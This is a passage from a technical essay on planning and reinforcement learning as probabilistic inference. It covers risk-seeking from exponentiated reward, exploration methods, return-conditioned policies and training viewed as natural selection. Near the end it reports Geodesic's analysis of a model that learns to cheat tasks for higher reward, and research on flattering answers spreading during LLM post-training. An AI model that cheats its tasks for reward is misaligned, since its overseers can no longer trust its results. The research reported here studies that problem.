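However, this policy is no longer the probability of an action given success. In the lottery, the log-probability of success is −2.59, and the best policy raises the bound only to −3.69. The gap of 1.10 is the KL divergence that remains between the robot's real behaviour and the posterior. No policy can close it, because lucky outcomes are more likely under the posterior than the robot can make them. Levine finds the repair "a bit unsatisfying" because it leaves the convenient framework of graphical models. The repair also requires specifying, separately from the success event, that the agent controls its actions but not the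 weather or the width of the stream.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) makes the same distinction. Conditioning on success specifies a single Bayesian update of the policy, whereas the variational version sets up a new control problem that an algorithm must solve. Approximation alone does not remove the optimism. According to *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026), a mean-field approximation, which treats groups of variables as independent, again tilts the dynamics towards high-value states unless the dynamics are held fixed.

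Tolpin keeps plain conditioning by treating the policy as the unknown, which puts the averaging over chance before the exponential. For a single choice such as the lottery, this gives the same 0.25% as Levine's repair, and the answer is a true posterior. But a filter on single attempts could not produce it, because each jump shows only one outcome. We would have to let each policy make many jumps and filter on the average. The two methods differ when the robot keeps returning to the same stream. A robot that draws one fixed policy from Tolpin's posterior sticks to it, while a robot with a soft policy chooses again on each visit.

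### Which inference is planning?

"Planning as inference" can refer to several different calculations, which Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) compare in *What type of inference is planning?* Marginal inference averages over everything unknown, including the agent's own later actions. Maximum a posteriori (MAP) inference finds the single most probable trajectory. Marginal MAP finds the best fixed sequence of actions, averaging over chance outcomes. They argue that planning differs from all three because it means finding the best policy, which can respond to what happens.

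Suppose the robot can either take a detour that succeeds 70% of the time or walk to a pair of gates, exactly one of which is open. It will see which one when it arrives, so a robot that looks before choosing a gate always gets through. Yet marginal MAP gives the gates a success probability of 0.5, because a fixed action sequence includes a choice of gate made before the robot can look. MAP also gives 0.5, the probability of any one successful trajectory through the gates, and marginal inference gives 0.5 because it averages over a later random choice of gate. All three methods therefore favour the detour, which they rate at 0.7.

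Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues express the difference through entropy. Each kind of inference maximises the same expression for how well a distribution of trajectories fits the rewards and dynamics, plus an entropy term:

| Kind of inference | Entropy added at each step |
|---|---|
| Marginal | H(s′, a given s) |
| Planning | H(s′ given s and a) |
| MAP | 0 |

Planning leaves out the policy's entropy, so it picks the best action outright. When the dynamics are deterministic, the planning and MAP terms agree, so MAP works well for planning in that setting.

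This does not remove the preference for risk. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues use a planning objective that scores a policy by (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward. At λ = 1 the jump still scores −2.30 and the bridge −3. Below about λ = 0.77 the bridge scores higher, and as λ approaches zero the score approaches the expected reward. The planner always takes the best action, so lowering λ reduces its preference for risk without making it act at random, whereas changing the temperature affected both. They also prove that marginal inference, which is plain conditioning, exactly solves a generalised maximum-entropy problem in which the agent values both randomness and risk, but we seldom face that problem.

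They tested the distinction on 5,000 small synthetic problems in which the only reward came at the end. Their approximate planning method, value belief propagation, outperformed even exact versions of other kinds of inference when the dynamics were highly random. When the dynamics were nearly deterministic, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because the new method's approximations then hurt performance more than using the wrong kind of inference did. On six domains from a 2011 planning competition, four of them close to deterministic, value belief propagation was competitive throughout and clearly outperformed a leading marginal MAP planner on the two more random ones. In another test, the agent could give up reward to reduce its need to react to the environment. The marginal MAP planner did so and earned 0.33, while value belief propagation kept its ability to react and earned 1.

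### Ignorance is different from chance

A jump that fails nine times in ten will still fail that often tomorrow. But if the robot doesn't know whether a plank will hold, it may find out by stepping on it once, and it can use the answer on every later crossing. A good learner should therefore be willing to give up some immediate reward for information.

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the standard inference framework ignores this. Their example is a gambling machine with N levers, the first of which always pays 1. The second pays either +2 every time or −2 every time, and the player considers the two equally likely. The remaining levers pay slightly less than 1. The best strategy for a long game is to try the second lever once. If it pays 2, the player keeps pulling it and has lost nothing. If it pays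 −2, the player has lost 3 compared with the first lever and never pulls the second again. The average loss, which they call regret, is 1.5.

Soft Q-learning, an algorithm built on the soft equations, uses only each lever's average payout, which is 0 for the second lever and about 1 for all the others. With 100 levers, the algorithm pulls the second lever about once in 270 turns at a temperature of 1, and about once in two million at a temperature of 0.1. Even at the best temperature, its regret grows in proportion to the number of levers. Thompson sampling, which draws one possible world from the player's beliefs and acts as if it were true, has a regret of 2 however many levers there are.

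The only change in their fix, K-learning, is that it averages the exponential of an action's value over the player's beliefs about that value. For the second lever, this is the average of exp(2/α) and exp(−2/α), where α is the temperature. With 100 levers and a temperature of 0.1, K-learning pulls the unknown lever 99% of the time. Its regret is at most 2.2.

This is the same logarithm of an expected exponential that led the robot into the stream. *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023) describes K-learning as a risk-seeking utility that turns uncertainty into value. The optimism is useful here because one pull of the lever removes the uncertainty and the benefit lasts, whereas the robot learns nothing new from a jump. An agent therefore needs to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, which it cannot do from a single probability for each outcome.

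The same paper also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid of N rows and N columns. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row at each step, moving left or right. Each move right incurs a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner, which the agent can reach only by moving right every time. An agent moving at random finds the reward about once in 2ᴺ attempts. Thompson sampling and K-learning still performed well as the grid grew, but soft Q-learning did not. The pattern was the same when neural networks replaced tables of values.

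This counts against the claim that maximising entropy is a natural way to explore, and against reading the "posterior" in Levine's framework as a belief about which actions are best. It does not affect the framework's equations for a known environment. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms of this family do extremely well where exploration is not the bottleneck.

### Giving optimality a meaning

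In *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023) replace the exponential formula by defining a state and action as optimal if the best policy for the true environment would reach that state and take that action. The agent does not know the true environment, so its beliefs about the environment determine the probability that a state and action are optimal.

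A chain of L states illustrates how conditioning on success can depart from good choice. At each state, the agent can leave with no reward or move right for a tiny penalty. The reward at the last state is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and it stays the same across attempts. The best policy is therefore either to leave at once or to go all the way. Soft Q-learning leaves with probability one half at every state, so it needs at least on the order of 2ᴸ attempts to reach the end, or about a million for a chain of 20.

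An agent that computes at each state the probability that moving right is best does no better, because that probability is always one half. It should instead compute the probability given that its earlier moves were also best. If moving right was the best first move, the reward at the end must be +1, so the agent should keep moving right with certainty. An agent that conditions this way leaves immediately half the time and otherwise continues to the end, which it reaches after two attempts on average.

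In Levine's derivation, once we know the current state, we can ignore whether earlier steps were optimal. This requires a known environment. When the environment is unknown, whether past steps were optimal is evidence about it, and conditioning on the whole history of success makes the agent explore consistently.

Computing this probability exactly is usually infeasible, so Tarbouriech and colleagues approximate it with a method called VAPOR. It chooses the probabilities λ(s, a) of visiting each state and action so as to maximise

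Σ λ(s, a) [ r̄(s, a) + σ(s, a) √( −2 log λ(s, a) ) ],

where r̄ is the expected reward under the agent's beliefs and σ measures its uncertainty about that reward. The second term rewards the agent for spreading its visits over things it knows little about. It disappears where σ is zero, so a fully informed agent simply maximises reward. They prove a limit on VAPOR's regret that is close to the best any algorithm could achieve.

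VAPOR learned DeepSea faster than Thompson sampling and K-learning on the larger grids. On 57 Atari games, a simplified version matched a standard agent's peak score with about half as much play. When that agent was given an ordinary entropy bonus, the simplified version matched its peak score with about two-thirds as much play. The simplified version uses a cruder form of entropy, so the Atari result is stronger evidence for weighting exploration by uncertainty than for the exact definition of optimality.

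Most later work has tried to address the criticism. *EUBRL* (2025) adds a yes/no "uncertainty" variable beside the optimality variable, which shifts the agent's reward towards exploring when it knows little and towards using what it has learned when it is confident. O'Donoghue and colleagues left open how to scale such methods up. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) presents one way to do so, an algorithm called DEVOTE that trains neural networks to estimate both a value and the uncertainty about it. DEVOTE outperformed strong exploration methods on several difficult benchmarks.

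*Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) partly defends the yes/no optimality variable by showing that it is compatible with exploration. In its bandit, hidden payouts drift over time, and the agent infers them given that its future steps will be optimal. The agent explores without an added bonus because this conditioning makes hidden states that favor future success more probable. Soft Q-learning fails to explore because it replaces the unknown payouts with their averages before inference.

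### Preferences as predictions

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, represents preferences as a prior over observations instead of as an event to condition on. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares it with Levine's approach. In Levine's model, the robot accurately forecasts what each action will do, and the optimality variable adds the preference separately. In active inference, the forecast is biased, so the robot expects to end up dry on the far bank and picks actions that make that happen.

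The difference affects exploration. The usual active inference objective includes expected information gain, so the agent seeks observations that will change its beliefs. The only exploration term in Levine's objective is the entropy of the policy, which encourages random actions. But Millidge and colleagues show that, in a fully observed environment, moving the preference from the prior to the likelihood reduces active inference to Levine's objective. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (Nuijten and Lukashchuk, 2025) reaches a related conclusion by writing active inference as another choice of entropy terms in the objective.

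*What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues, 2026) tests these terms separately in three grid worlds. In Frozen Lake, the agent can switch on a scanner that makes all its later readings of the holes' locations more accurate. In RockSample, it can take a noisy reading of a rock before deciding whether to collect it. In Wumpus World, it has to locate hazards from faint signals. The table gives averages over 1,000 episodes.

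| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain conditioning | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| With planning correction | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| With dynamics correction as well | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Full active inference | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from the terms for information. Without them, the agent in RockSample goes straight to the exit, because sampling an unchecked rock is not worth the risk and checking it earns no reward by itself.

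These simpler planners assign no value to a reading because they hold their beliefs about the environment fixed while planning, so they cannot account for how a reading would change their later decisions. A planner that did account for this would check the rocks for reward alone, like the player who tries the unknown lever once. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps planned ahead, and an information bonus is a substitute that needs less computation.

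## Policies trained by conditioning on the outcome

Nobody observes Levine's optimality variable, but a log of past attempts records the return of each one. Engineers can therefore train a network to predict which action an agent took, given the state and the return that followed, and then give it a high return as input when choosing new actions. This return-conditioned policy is trained by supervised learning, which means fitting a network to examples of correct answers.

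### Returns as commands

Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed giving rewards to the network as inputs that define its task, whereas standard methods predict them. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, built a working version. Its commands have the form "obtain a return of d in the next h steps", and the network estimates

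P( action = a | state = s, return over the next h steps = d ).

With few states, we can do this by counting what share of the recorded h-step stretches that start in s and earn d began with a. A network can also handle commands that don't exactly match anything in the records. To make a training example, the algorithm picks a moment in a recorded attempt, looks up how much reward and how many steps remained, and uses the action taken at that moment as the correct answer. Even an attempt with a very low return is useful for training, because it shows how to get that return.

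As the agent acts, it subtracts each reward from the desired return and each step from the time allowed. Srivastava and colleagues started with random behaviour and then alternated between training and acting. They set each new desired return between the average return of the best attempts so far and one standard deviation above that average, and kept only the best attempts for further training. The method was competitive with standard algorithms on three of four simulated tasks and slower on the fourth.

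*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recordings. Its network is a transformer, the type used in language models, which reads a sequence of states, actions and returns still to come, and predicts the next action. In one test, the agent had to pick up a key to earn a reward at a door two rooms later. With 1,000 random trajectories as training data, the Decision Transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 13.1% for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a strong offline method based on the Bellman equation, and 3.1% for random behaviour.

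Copying only the successful trajectories did almost as well, at 69.9%. On simulated robots with plentiful data, copying the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7, about the same as the Decision Transformer's 56.1. The Decision Transformer did clearly better on Atari games with scarce data, such as Breakout, where it scored 267.5 and copying the best tenth scored 28.5. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its use of all the trajectories, including those far from the requested return. Researchers still build on the design. *Decision Titan* (2026), for example, gives it a longer memory.

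### Luck in the records

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the ideal result of this training as

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s),

where g is the requested return and β is the policy that produced the recordings. This is Bayes' rule with the recorded behaviour as the prior, so the bias towards lucky outcomes carries over. Suppose we train the park robot on its random attempts at the stream and request a return of 0. It will jump every time, because only jumps ever earned 0. If we request −3, it will always take the bridge. The robot behaves well only if we already know the best return it can reliably get.

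Conditioning on the right target return can still produce a poor policy. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example with one safe action, which always pays 1, and two gambles. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. If the recorded agent chose at random, a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1 used this gamble. A policy conditioned on a return of 1 therefore takes this gamble a third of the time and averages −0.17.

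Paster and colleagues prove that such a policy reliably achieves a goal only if conditioning on the goal leaves the dynamics unchanged. Their method, ESPER, sorts trajectories into groups that carry no information about how chance turned out, and labels each trajectory with its group's average return. In the stream example, ESPER would label every jump −9 and every bridge crossing −3. Like Tolpin's approach, it averages over chance before conditioning.

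They compared the methods on the gambling example, on Connect Four against an opponent with a random weakness, and on a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048. The best possible average return is 1 in each.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Increasing the data twentyfold, to five million frames, did not help the Decision Transformer on the game 2048. More data only gives a more accurate estimate of the same biased distribution.

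Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove how far the expected return can fall short of the target. Let ε be the largest probability that a step departs from its usual result, α the share of recordings that achieve the target, and H the number of steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1. If the agent lowers its target by each reward it receives, the shortfall is at most

ε (1/α + 2) H².

With ten steps and ε = 0.001, the bound is 1.2 if one in ten recordings achieves the target. If only one in a hundred does, the bound is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. With no randomness, a target equal to the best achievable return gives an optimal policy if some recordings achieve it.

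In some problems, no target return produces the best policy. For example, a good lever might pay 1 with probability 0.9 and a bad lever with probability 0.1, with both paying 0 otherwise. If the recorded players pulled the good lever only 10% of the time, each lever accounts for half of the wins. A policy conditioned on winning therefore pulls them equally often and wins 50% of the time, while always pulling the good lever would win 90% of the time. Conditioning on a return of 0 gives a policy that wins even less often.

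Even when the environment has no randomness, if good trajectories require many unusual choices in a row, the number of recorded trajectories needed can grow exponentially with their length. Return-conditioned policies also cannot, in general, join the good first half of one trajectory to the good second half of another. Methods based on the Bellman equation can do this because they learn from individual steps. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' experiments, these methods performed better on most benchmark datasets, while return-conditioned policies did well on a small set of skilled human demonstrations.

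### Why repetition can make a policy worse

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (2022) concerns cases where upside-down reinforcement learning does not correct its early mistakes, even though it trains repeatedly on its own attempts. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (2025) is more reassuring about almost deterministic environments, since it proves that the learned policies and their values vary continuously around the deterministic case.

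*Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) explains one way that repetition does harm. It studies outcome-conditioned behavioural cloning, in which any recorded outcome, such as a place to reach, can be the command.

Suppose the park robot throws litter towards two bins. A hard throw lands in the far bin 60% of the time and in the near bin 40%. A soft throw lands in the near bin 50% of the time and otherwise misses. The robot starts with the best policy for each command, throwing hard for the far bin and softly for the near one. After 500 throws of each kind, the near bin has received 200 hard throws and 250 soft ones. A network trained on these records throws softly only 56% of the time when the command is "near bin". Its success rate for that command falls from 50% to 46%, and to 43% after another round of throwing and training. Eventually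 it always throws hard, even for the near bin, and succeeds at that command 40% of the time.

Eysenbach and colleagues divide each round into two steps. The first pools the records, which averages the policies for different commands. The second conditions on an outcome, which favours the actions that tend to produce it. Conditioning improves on the average policy, but that average may be much worse than the policy the robot already had.

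Their correction trains a second network, π_N(a | s), to predict actions without seeing the outcome. The new policy for outcome e is proportional to

β(a | s, e) × π(a | s, e) / π_N(a | s),

where β is the previous policy for that command and π is the newly trained network. The ratio measures how much each action helps, and applying it to the old policy keeps the robot throwing softly at the near bin. On five standard tasks the median improvement was only 3%. It rose to 149% when Eysenbach and colleagues skewed the actions, and to 62% when they skewed the goals. Standard benchmarks may therefore hide the problem because their data are so balanced.

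The problem also disappears if the robot is given only one outcome to aim for during data collection, because there is then nothing to average. Each round becomes a step of the expectation-maximisation that Dayan and Hinton analysed. If the robot starts with equal numbers of hard and soft throws and always aims at the near bin, the odds of a soft throw are multiplied by 5/4 each round.

### Incoherence

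An agent's own later choices can mislead it just as luck can. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, illustrate this with a mountain race. A runner chooses between a ridge and a forest, and each trail then forks. On the ridge, one fork guarantees victory and the other leads into a chasm. In the forest, each fork gives a 75% chance of winning.

If runners choose at random, 50% of those on the ridge win and 75% of those in the forest do. A policy conditioned on winning therefore takes the ridge only 40% of the time. But this policy would always choose the correct fork on the ridge, so it would always win there. Conditioning undervalues the ridge because it uses the win rate of runners who choose the fork at random.

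To measure the mismatch, Karwowski and Douglas redefine the soft value functions for a given policy π:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp V^π(s′) ],

V^π(s) = log E_{a∼π}[ exp Q^π(s, a) ].

The average in the second line is over the policy's own actions, rather than a fixed prior over actions as in Levine's version, so Q^π(s, a) is the log-probability of success if the agent takes action a and follows π from then on. A policy is coherent at temperature δ if its action probabilities are proportional to exp(Q^π(s, a) / δ). Its incoherence is the KL divergence of its trajectory distribution from that of the policy defined by this formula.

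The remedy is to let the conditioned policy act, retrain the model on all its attempts, and condition again. The table shows this procedure applied to the race.

| Rounds of conditioning | Takes the ridge | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 85% |
| 2 | 47% | 87% |
| 3 | 54% | 89% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% |

Karwowski and Douglas prove that performance never falls from one round to the next. Each round multiplies an action's probability by its chance of success under the current policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Actions with an above-average chance of success become more likely, so the average chance of success cannot fall. Working backwards from the last step extends the argument to the whole trajectory. If every action starts with nonzero probability, the policies converge to an optimal one.

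At δ = 1, the incoherence in the race is 0.059 after one round, 0.021 after two and 0.002 after three. It then rises again, because the policy becomes more decisive than a coherent policy at that temperature. This rise is consistent with Karwowski and Douglas's proof that incoherence vanishes in the limit of many rounds, because the proof requires δ to approach zero as well.

They also show that, with deterministic dynamics, k rounds of retraining give the same policy as conditioning once at a temperature of 1/k. This extends the earlier result about repeated filtering to policies that choose again at every step. Retraining is also equivalent to adding the logarithm of the current policy's action probabilities to the original reward and conditioning again from a uniform prior, so a habit acquired in one round has the same effect in the next as extra reward.

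With stochastic dynamics, retraining still matches this change to the reward, but it no longer matches a lower temperature. Karwowski and Douglas state their guarantee in terms of return, but their proof concerns the probability of success. Return and the probability of success agree in the race, where the only reward is for winning. At the stream, retraining increases the robot's share of jumps from 50% to 67% and then 80%. Its probability of "success" rises, but its expected reward falls from −6 to −7.0 and then −7.8. Retraining removes the false assumption about later choices, but not the preference for risk that comes from exponentiating reward.

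Karwowski and Douglas tested their results only on toy problems. They cite other researchers' finding that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed where the actions that look best under random play are also best under optimal play. Incoherence does little harm in such environments, which suggests that standard algorithms may behave somewhat like conditioned policies. Karwowski and Douglas leave a precise version of this connection to future work.

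### Learning by acting and learning by watching

Retraining also replaces other agents' records with the agent's own, which changes what can be inferred from the data about cause and effect. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) gives the example of a coach who watches players shoot but cannot see who is injured. Half the players are healthy, and they shoot 80% of the time and score with half of their shots. The injured players shoot 20% of the time and score with a tenth of their shots. The coach sees 42% of shots go in. If the coach ordered everyone to shoot, only 30% would go in, because a larger share of the shots would come from injured players.

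Health is a confounder here, a hidden common cause of the action and the reward. Players who learn from their own shots know whether they are injured and can take it into account. Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own actions generally has access to whatever influenced them, so the reward it observes after an action reflects the action's effect. The same can be true of recorded data if the learner sees everything the recorded agent saw. Records of Go games meet this condition because the whole board is visible.

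*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) treats such hidden variables and incoherence as separate sources of failure. A model trained on the coach's records might infer from its own decision to shoot that it is healthy, because a real player's decision to shoot is evidence of health.

An agent that learns from its own actions avoids this confounding, but its successes may still be due to luck. Schulte and Poupart's argument concerns the probability of a reward given an action, whereas a return-conditioned policy uses the probability of an action given a reward. In the stream example, the successful jumps are a misleading sample even though the robot made every jump itself.

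### Is the target return a goal?

A return-conditioned policy imitates what agents did when they obtained a given return, whether or not they were trying to obtain it. In the key-and-door test, trajectories from agents acting at random were enough to train a successful policy.

The user sets the target. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal model as a family of policies, one for each target. According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users generally set the initial target above the highest return theoretically possible, but they can also set a low one. Chen and colleagues found that the return obtained closely followed the one requested, almost exactly in Pong and two simulated-robot tasks. A system that plays well or badly on request is hard to describe as pursuing reward for its own sake.

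This reading is less secure after online training, which concentrates on high returns. Srivastava and colleagues checked whether their agents still responded to the command or had settled into a single high-scoring behaviour. For an agent that had learned to land a simulated spacecraft, the correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98, although most of its later training used returns close to the maximum. Some other agents did not produce very low returns when asked to. The network design also helped. Srivastava and colleagues chose architectures that make the command difficult to ignore, because simply adding it to the other inputs had given very inconsistent results.

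If training only ever uses one command, nothing trains the network to respond to it. After ten rounds in the mountain race, the runner wins 97% of the time without any further conditioning. The tendency to succeed is now part of the policy rather than supplied by the user, but the runner need not represent winning, just as the robot with fixed reflexes need not represent reward. Changing the target return can show whether a policy still depends on the command. If the behaviour stays the same, the test cannot distinguish a learned goal from a set of habits.

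## Training as selection among behaviours

The runner in the mountain race came to win 97% of the time because each round of training strengthened whatever had succeeded in the round before. Population geneticists study the same kind of process. We can treat a policy's behaviours as a population, with each behaviour's probability as its share, and ask how reward changes those shares.

### One round of selection

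Suppose the park robot closes its gripper slowly in 20% of its attempts and quickly in the rest. A slow grip holds the litter 80% of the time and a quick one 40%. In 1,000 attempts, 160 of the 200 slow grips succeed, and so do 320 of the 800 quick ones. If we retrain the robot to copy its 480 successes, it will grip slowly a third of the time. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(slow | success) = 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.48 = 1/3.

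A biologist would reach it through the Price equation. Let z be 1 for a slow grip and 0 for a quick one, and let w be fitness in Gardner's sense, which here is a grip's success rate divided by the average success rate of 0.48. The change in the average of z is then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E[ w Δz ].

The first term is selection, and the second is transmission, which covers any change in the trait between a parent and its copies. Fitness is 1.67 for slow grips and 0.83 for quick ones, so the covariance is 0.133. The copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero, and the prevalence of slow grips rises from 0.2 to 0.333. If one in ten copies of a slow grip came out quick, the transmission term would be −0.033 and the new prevalence 0.3. Conditioning has no transmission term because it never alters the units it keeps.

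Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for a language model in training. Their population consists of prompt-answer pairs, and the fitness of a pair is its probability after a training step divided by its probability before. A flattering answer is flattering whichever version of the model writes it, so the transmission term is zero for traits of the text. The term can be nonzero for traits measured inside the model, because training may change how the model represents them.

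### Learning rules as selection

In continuous time, selection follows the replicator equation,

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ ( fᵢ − f̄ ),

where pᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ is its growth rate and f̄ is the average growth rate. Types that grow faster than average spread, and two types with the same growth rate keep the same ratio to each other.

Some learning rules have this form. An exponentiated update multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of its expected reward, then rescales:

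π_new(a) ∝ π(a) exp( η r(a) ),

where η is the learning rate. In small steps, this is the replicator equation with reward as the growth rate. Computer scientists know the rule as multiplicative weights. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, credit Chastain and colleagues with showing that weak selection on independently recombining genes follows it too.

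The natural policy gradient leads to the same update. It takes the steepest step for a given change in the policy's probabilities, measured by KL divergence, whereas the ordinary gradient takes the steepest step for a given change in the parameters. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(θₐ). The natural step adds ηA(a) to each θₐ, where the advantage A(a) is the action's expected reward minus the policy's average. The average cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, which leaves the exponentiated update.

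Ordinary policy gradient on the same softmax adds ηπ(a)A(a) to the logit of action a. The extra factor π(a) favours actions that are already common, because the robot tries them more often. In a LessWrong post, the research group Geodesic proves a consequence of this in continuous time. If two actions share the highest reward and at least one other action is worse, the one that starts out more likely keeps becoming more likely relative to the other.

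For example, suppose the robot picks up bottles by the neck 20% of the time, by the base 10% and by the label 70%. Gripping the neck or the base always works, and gripping the label never does. The table compares the two rules as the robot improves.

| Success rate reached | Neck grips per base grip, exponentiated update | Neck grips per base grip, softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 | 2 |
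| 90% | 2 | 5 |
| 99% | 2 | 14 |
| 99.9% | 2 | 43 |

The exponentiated update preserves the odds between the two equally rewarded grips, just as Bayes' rule preserves the prior odds between equally good explanations. The softmax gradient widens the gap between their probabilities.

Training can also favour an action with a lower reward for a while. Geodesic considers a model that can solve tasks honestly, for an average reward of 0.8, or cheat, for a reward of 1. If the model starts with 10% honest solutions, 1% cheating and 89% failures that earn nothing, the first gradient step raises the parameter for honesty nearly eight times as much as the one for cheating. The model therefore learns to be honest first, but switches to cheating with enough training. Real algorithms estimate the gradient from a limited number of attempts, so chance also affects what the model learns. In Geodesic's simulations,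 some runs tried cheating early and learned it, although the exact gradient from the same starting point led to honesty over the same number of steps.

Reward-weighted regression, a method from robotics, carries out selection by supervised learning. The robot makes a batch of attempts, and we fit the policy to them as examples, weighting each attempt by its reward. This is a form of the expectation-maximisation that Dayan and Hinton analysed. The expectation step finds how probable each attempt is given success,

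q(τ) ∝ π_old(τ) × R(τ),

where π_old(τ) is the attempt's probability under the old policy and R(τ) is its reward, which must not be negative. The maximisation step chooses the policy that makes attempts drawn from q most probable. For a single choice and a policy flexible enough to match q, each action's probability is multiplied by its average reward and rescaled. This is the update that took the slow grip from 20% to a third.

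When a policy cannot match q exactly, reward-weighted regression minimises the KL divergence of q from the policy. Levine's variational method minimises the divergence in the other direction, which can give very different results. Suppose the robot can pass a bench on the left or the right, but its policy can only represent one steering angle plus some random variation. Reward-weighted regression spreads the policy over both successful routes and may centre it between them, on the bench, while Levine's method can produce a policy that keeps to one side.

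Some versions of reward-weighted regression first exponentiate the reward of each attempt, which restores the preference for jumping the stream. Exponentiated updates and policy gradients favour the bridge because they use the average reward of each action, so selection by reward is not always risk-seeking.

### Counting the same evidence again

Copying successes matches Bayes' rule only for the first round. Each round doubles the odds of a slow grip, which start at 1 to 4. After ten rounds they are 256 to 1, and the robot grips slowly 99.6% of the time. Conditioning ten times on the same successes would still give a slow grip a probability of one third, because repeating an observation adds no information.

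The success rates here are fixed and known, so new attempts add no evidence about how well each grip works, yet the odds keep doubling. The resulting 99.6% is much too high as a belief about how successful attempts were made. It is still an improvement as a policy, because the robot now succeeds 80% of the time, up from 53% after one round.

The figure of 99.6% is instead the correct posterior probability that the robot picked the slow grip, given that it chose one grip at the start, kept it for ten attempts and succeeded every time. Each extra round of training adds another success to this condition, so the posterior depends on the number of rounds. Unless something constrains the policy, further training keeps changing the posterior until one behaviour has almost all the probability or several equally good ones share it.

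McGee and colleagues study the information a population gains during this process. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura related the information gained when a better gene replaces a worse one to the growth the population missed by not having the better gene from the start. McGee and colleagues find that Kimura's model does not fit experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*. They replace his measure of missed growth with regret, a concept from learning theory, which compares the growth of the evolving lineage with that of a fixed population in the same environments. They prove that the information gained cannot exceed the regret, even if the environment changes arbitrarily.

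The robot's grip illustrates how information and regret are related. In the table, information is the KL divergence of the current mix of grips from the original mix, and regret is the logarithm of how much more an all-slow population would have grown.

| Rounds | Slow grips | Information gained | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 67% | 0.51 | 1.20 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 1.58 | 1.61 |

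Both approach 1.61, the logarithm of 5, because the slow grip began with a fifth of the population. A behaviour that started out rarer would give more information by taking over, but the robot would lose more reward while the behaviour spread. McGee and colleagues quote the biologist Joseph Felsenstein's remark that the cost of selection exists because "natural selection is less efficient than divine intervention".

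The frequencies of the grips contain the information about which grip works in this park. A trained robot stores those frequencies in the parameters of its policy.

### Variation to select from

Selection can strengthen a rare behaviour only if it occurs and succeeds during training. Many language models learn through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A group in which every answer gets the same score provides no learning signal. If a new method appears in one answer per thousand, about 0.8% of groups of eight will contain it, or about 13 of the 1,600 groups in a run.

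*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this with small models in a synthetic world, where a model has to switch to a new action after its own failures. The outcome depended on how many groups were expected to contain a success with the new action. Below a threshold, training only strengthened the model's existing behaviours, while above it the model discovered the new action and applied it across that world's rules. Near the threshold, the result depended on chance, so a single run could mislead in either direction. The models had at most 85 million parameters, and a formula fitted to 13 training recipes failed for new model sizes, so the threshold does not carry over directly to large models.

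In Bayesian updating, favourable evidence raises the probability of a hypothesis even if its prior probability is one in a million. Training differs because a behaviour that rare will probably never occur in a short run, and if it never occurs, any advantage it has makes no difference.

### Traits that reward does not mention

The Price equation applies to any trait, including one with no effect on success. If such a trait happens to be more common among successful attempts, its covariance with fitness is positive and it spreads. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking". They compare it to the silver foxes that Dmitry Belyaev bred for tameness alone. Within a few generations, the foxes also had spotted coats, floppy ears and curled tails.

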